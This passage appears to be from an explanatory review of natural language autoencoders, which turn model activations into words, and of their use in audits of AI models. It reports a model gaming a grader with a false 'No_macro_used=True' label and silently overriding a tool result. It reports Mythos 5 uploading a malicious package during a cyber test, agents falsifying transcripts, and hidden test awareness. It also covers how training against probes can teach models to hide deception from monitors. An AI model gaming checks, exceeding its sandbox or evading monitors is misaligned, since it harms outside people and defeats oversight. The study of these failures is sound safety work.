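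Their evaluations are also some of the best evidence that NLAs can reveal more than a model can report. They asked Qwen to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text. Text inversion alone doesn't easily explain this, though the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did even better from the text alone.

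None of their changes made the NLA better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this, but Denamganaï's probe found it in two other models, so the verbalizer could instead be missing it. Longer training made the NLA worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as its reconstructions improved.

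Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but it doesn't reduce the ordinary loss, because the average of the remaining activations is still (0, 0). Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description shows that (1, 0) is correct, so the verbalizer earns a reward.

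The table shows the percentage of claims that the source contradicted or did not support. The two methods' descriptions were about equally useful for answering questions.

| Model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

This is an improvement, but most of the claims still have no support in the text. Flow-NLA still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, even if the wording is false.

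Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and another to answer questions using only that reconstruction. This improved answers about the gist of a text by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best competing method, and answers about details by up to 9.3 points. It also lets people see where a wrong answer came from. But the method deliberately does what critics of oracles call text inversion, so it is better for finding out what a model has read than how the model interpreted it.

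Dingeto's solution is to change the target model. During its training, small linear classifiers use its activations to predict chosen content, such as which words have recently appeared. The model learns to predict text while keeping that content easy for the classifiers to detect. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, new probes then separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The NLA itself improved less. Of the words it named, 44% to 46% were correct, compared with 6% in the control.

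This works only for content that the developers choose in advance and build into the model's training. It also doesn't make the model use the content it stores. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behavior barely changed.

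## What audits of production models have read

Before Anthropic releases a model, its researchers look for unsafe or strange behavior and try to find the causes. In their audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, they also read activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words but often get details wrong. Nobody had planted a belief in these models, so the researchers had no known answer to compare a description with, and how far it can be trusted depends on what other evidence they could check.

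### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and that the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model suspected that the user's first language was Russian.

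The researchers then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

Because the model seemed to give too much weight to such slight cues, the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect traces of another language in English text. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

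This is a good independent check, because the faulty examples exist regardless of what the NLA outputs. It doesn't prove that the examples caused the problem, which would require training a model without them. It also doesn't show that the model believed anything about the user. The faulty examples reward a model for predicting the language of the response. It could do that without representing a Russian-speaking person, and the verbalizer may have added that person.

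### 491 or 492

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. They also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

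They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which traces how features affect the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier one had more influence. This is good evidence about where 491 came from. The evidence that the model had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on certain words not appearing in earlier NLA descriptions, which leave a lot out.

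The 491 looks more like an ordinary belief than most of what these audits found, because the model had computed it, received evidence against it, and still used it.

### A false label in a script

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. It used one anyway, in a script that began with the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading the grader.

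Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not directly test this reading. Their experiment with odd and even numbers comes closest, showing that an unspoken representation of a reward can affect an answer, but in a different model and task. The false line is suspicious in itself, since it's hard to see what else it was for. But it came at the top of the script, so the model may have meant to comply when it wrote the line and then failed to. To test the reading, researchers could tell the model that nobody will grade the script, or edit the description and steer with the difference, and see whether the line disappears.

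### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test reveals little about how it would behave otherwise. This problem has led to a public disagreement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

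Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

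To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then checked the descriptions for references to a test. If it found even one, the transcript counted as "aware". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

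Nobody can directly verify whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so the researchers changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the readings changed too.

Researchers compared transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of safety and nine of ability, with transcripts of real use. In 10 of the evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test in its own text. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic puts the share at 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary chats.

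The researchers use the 4% as a rough estimate of the method's false-alarm rate. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate, but a result just above 5% might not be.

The researchers made a steering vector by comparing activations from two similar prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. Adding the vector increased the share of aware transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share. In three other sets of transcripts, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the NLA readings and the model's own mentions of a test.

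Researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone asking which compound they had just made in the lab. The share of transcripts in which the model showed awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

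### Recognizing an exam question

From these results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. The readings respond to something related to testing, but it may not always be a belief that a test is going on. Descriptions that counted as showing awareness include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is the science question set that included the chemistry problem). A model could recognize a test's format without believing that it is being tested, as a student does when she practices on old exam papers. The two Claude Code transcripts have the same problem, because a conversation about designing evaluations involves the idea of a test even though the conversation is not itself a test.

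The experiments don't remove this doubt. Rewriting a question makes it look less like an exam question, so the readings should fall even if the model only recognizes formats. Steering adds a representation of testing to the activations that the NLA reads, so it shows that the NLA can detect that representation, but not what the model believed about its situation beforehand. The description from the blackmail test is better evidence of a belief because it is about the model's own situation, but that also makes it harder to check.

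### Why the percentages are only relative

In the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model openly stated it. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations in which the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. The mention takes up only a few tokens in a response that can be thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens will often miss it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the descriptions of tokens right next to the mention didn't include any suspicion. So the NLA missed something that the model was about to write or had just written.

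They advise using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test one time in five. The figure also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a probability p of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript with n sampled tokens counts as aware is

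chance of "aware" = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this is 4.9% for 50 tokens and 39% for 500, even though the model is the same. Comparing 50 random tokens from each response can also mislead, because if the suspicion is confined to one part of a response, the sample is more likely to miss it in a long response than in a short one. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation is therefore safer than comparing a short quiz with a long simulation.

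Researchers could also stop the model and ask whether it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question itself might prompt the suspicion, and a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer can infer less because it sees only one activation. They add that ordinary probes might work as well.

### Did Mythos 5 think the internet was a simulation?

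By September 2026, Anthropic was using internal readings to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

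In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from the model's behavior. Anthropic showed the outputs of the model's tools one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model from shortly before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.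 It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Anthropic then looked for doubts in the activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions contained signs that it was real. Anthropic also used a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, but says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs.

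Even "weakly" may be too strong for the 44 actions, which Anthropic reports without a control. In one, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA's description referred to a real Stripe page that had just loaded. "Real" could mean that the page worked. It could also be the verbalizer's own inference. The verbalizer gets a single activation with little of the surrounding context, much like the copies of Mythos 5 that were shown one output at a time and usually judged it to be real.

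Anthropic also asked the model follow-up questions and applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalizing, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that this phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

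In another model, an internal research model, the NLA found signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model chose to stop. However, the model stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers that ruled out attacking a real target. If those 15 were the comparison, there was about an even chance of finding no signs among them even if signs were equally common in both groups.

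Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation looks more like a working assumption, such as a defence lawyer's that her client is innocent, than a belief. The claim let the model continue the task, and it barely changed in response to evidence. The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. But this interpretation depends mainly on behavior, and Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more than the interpretability results.

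### From investigations to monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor the 91-page report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used activations as evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear in neither report. Someone at OpenAI may still have read the activations. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. It found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

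Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

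Companies have therefore begun to monitor activations directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and human responders. Probes suit this position because they take little extra computation, as the model computes the activations anyway. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. Such a signal can be useful for monitoring whether or not the title is right that the model "knows" it is cheating.

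NLAs take much more compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about every activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

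These monitors are part of the team's move away from complete explanations, which have proved difficult. The team wants its new work to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, for example by detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't mention and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model, but somebody has to measure how often it misses things. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

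### What outsiders can verify

Almost all the evidence in these audits comes from the company that made the models. Outside researchers can study the NLAs it released for open models, but to check a reading from Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview they would need those models' activations, which they don't have. Access to the public version of a model isn't enough either, because some of the behavior, such as the replies in Russian, came from early versions.

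Anthropic has published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can judge how strong the evidence was that the internet was real. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information, but doesn't mention activations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If that access includes activations, the evaluators could rerun the NLA on the same transcripts, add the missing controls, and try a probe that Anthropic had not chosen.

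### Training against a reader

A company that finds signs of deception in a model's activations may be tempted to train the model until the signs disappear. Suppose a probe for deception uses the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a deceptive answer has the activation (3, 1), which scores 2.6. If training penalizes high scores, the model may stop deceiving people. Or it may keep deceiving them while the activation shifts to (3, −2.25), which scores 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, and its later layers come to use only the first number. The probe would then miss the deception. Researchers could train a new probe, but they would need another way to know which answers were deceptive.

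OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result for written reasoning. Penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior, and it taught the model to hide its intent. An NLA might be no safer than a probe, because training could favor activations that the NLA describes in harmless words.

Milder forms of pressure carry some of the same risk. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one that shows the fewest signs of deception, it may be choosing the one whose deception its tools are worst at detecting. It is safer for researchers to use a reading to find the cause of a problem, as long as they test the fix another way. For instance, after removing the faulty translations, they could check whether the model answers English prompts in English.
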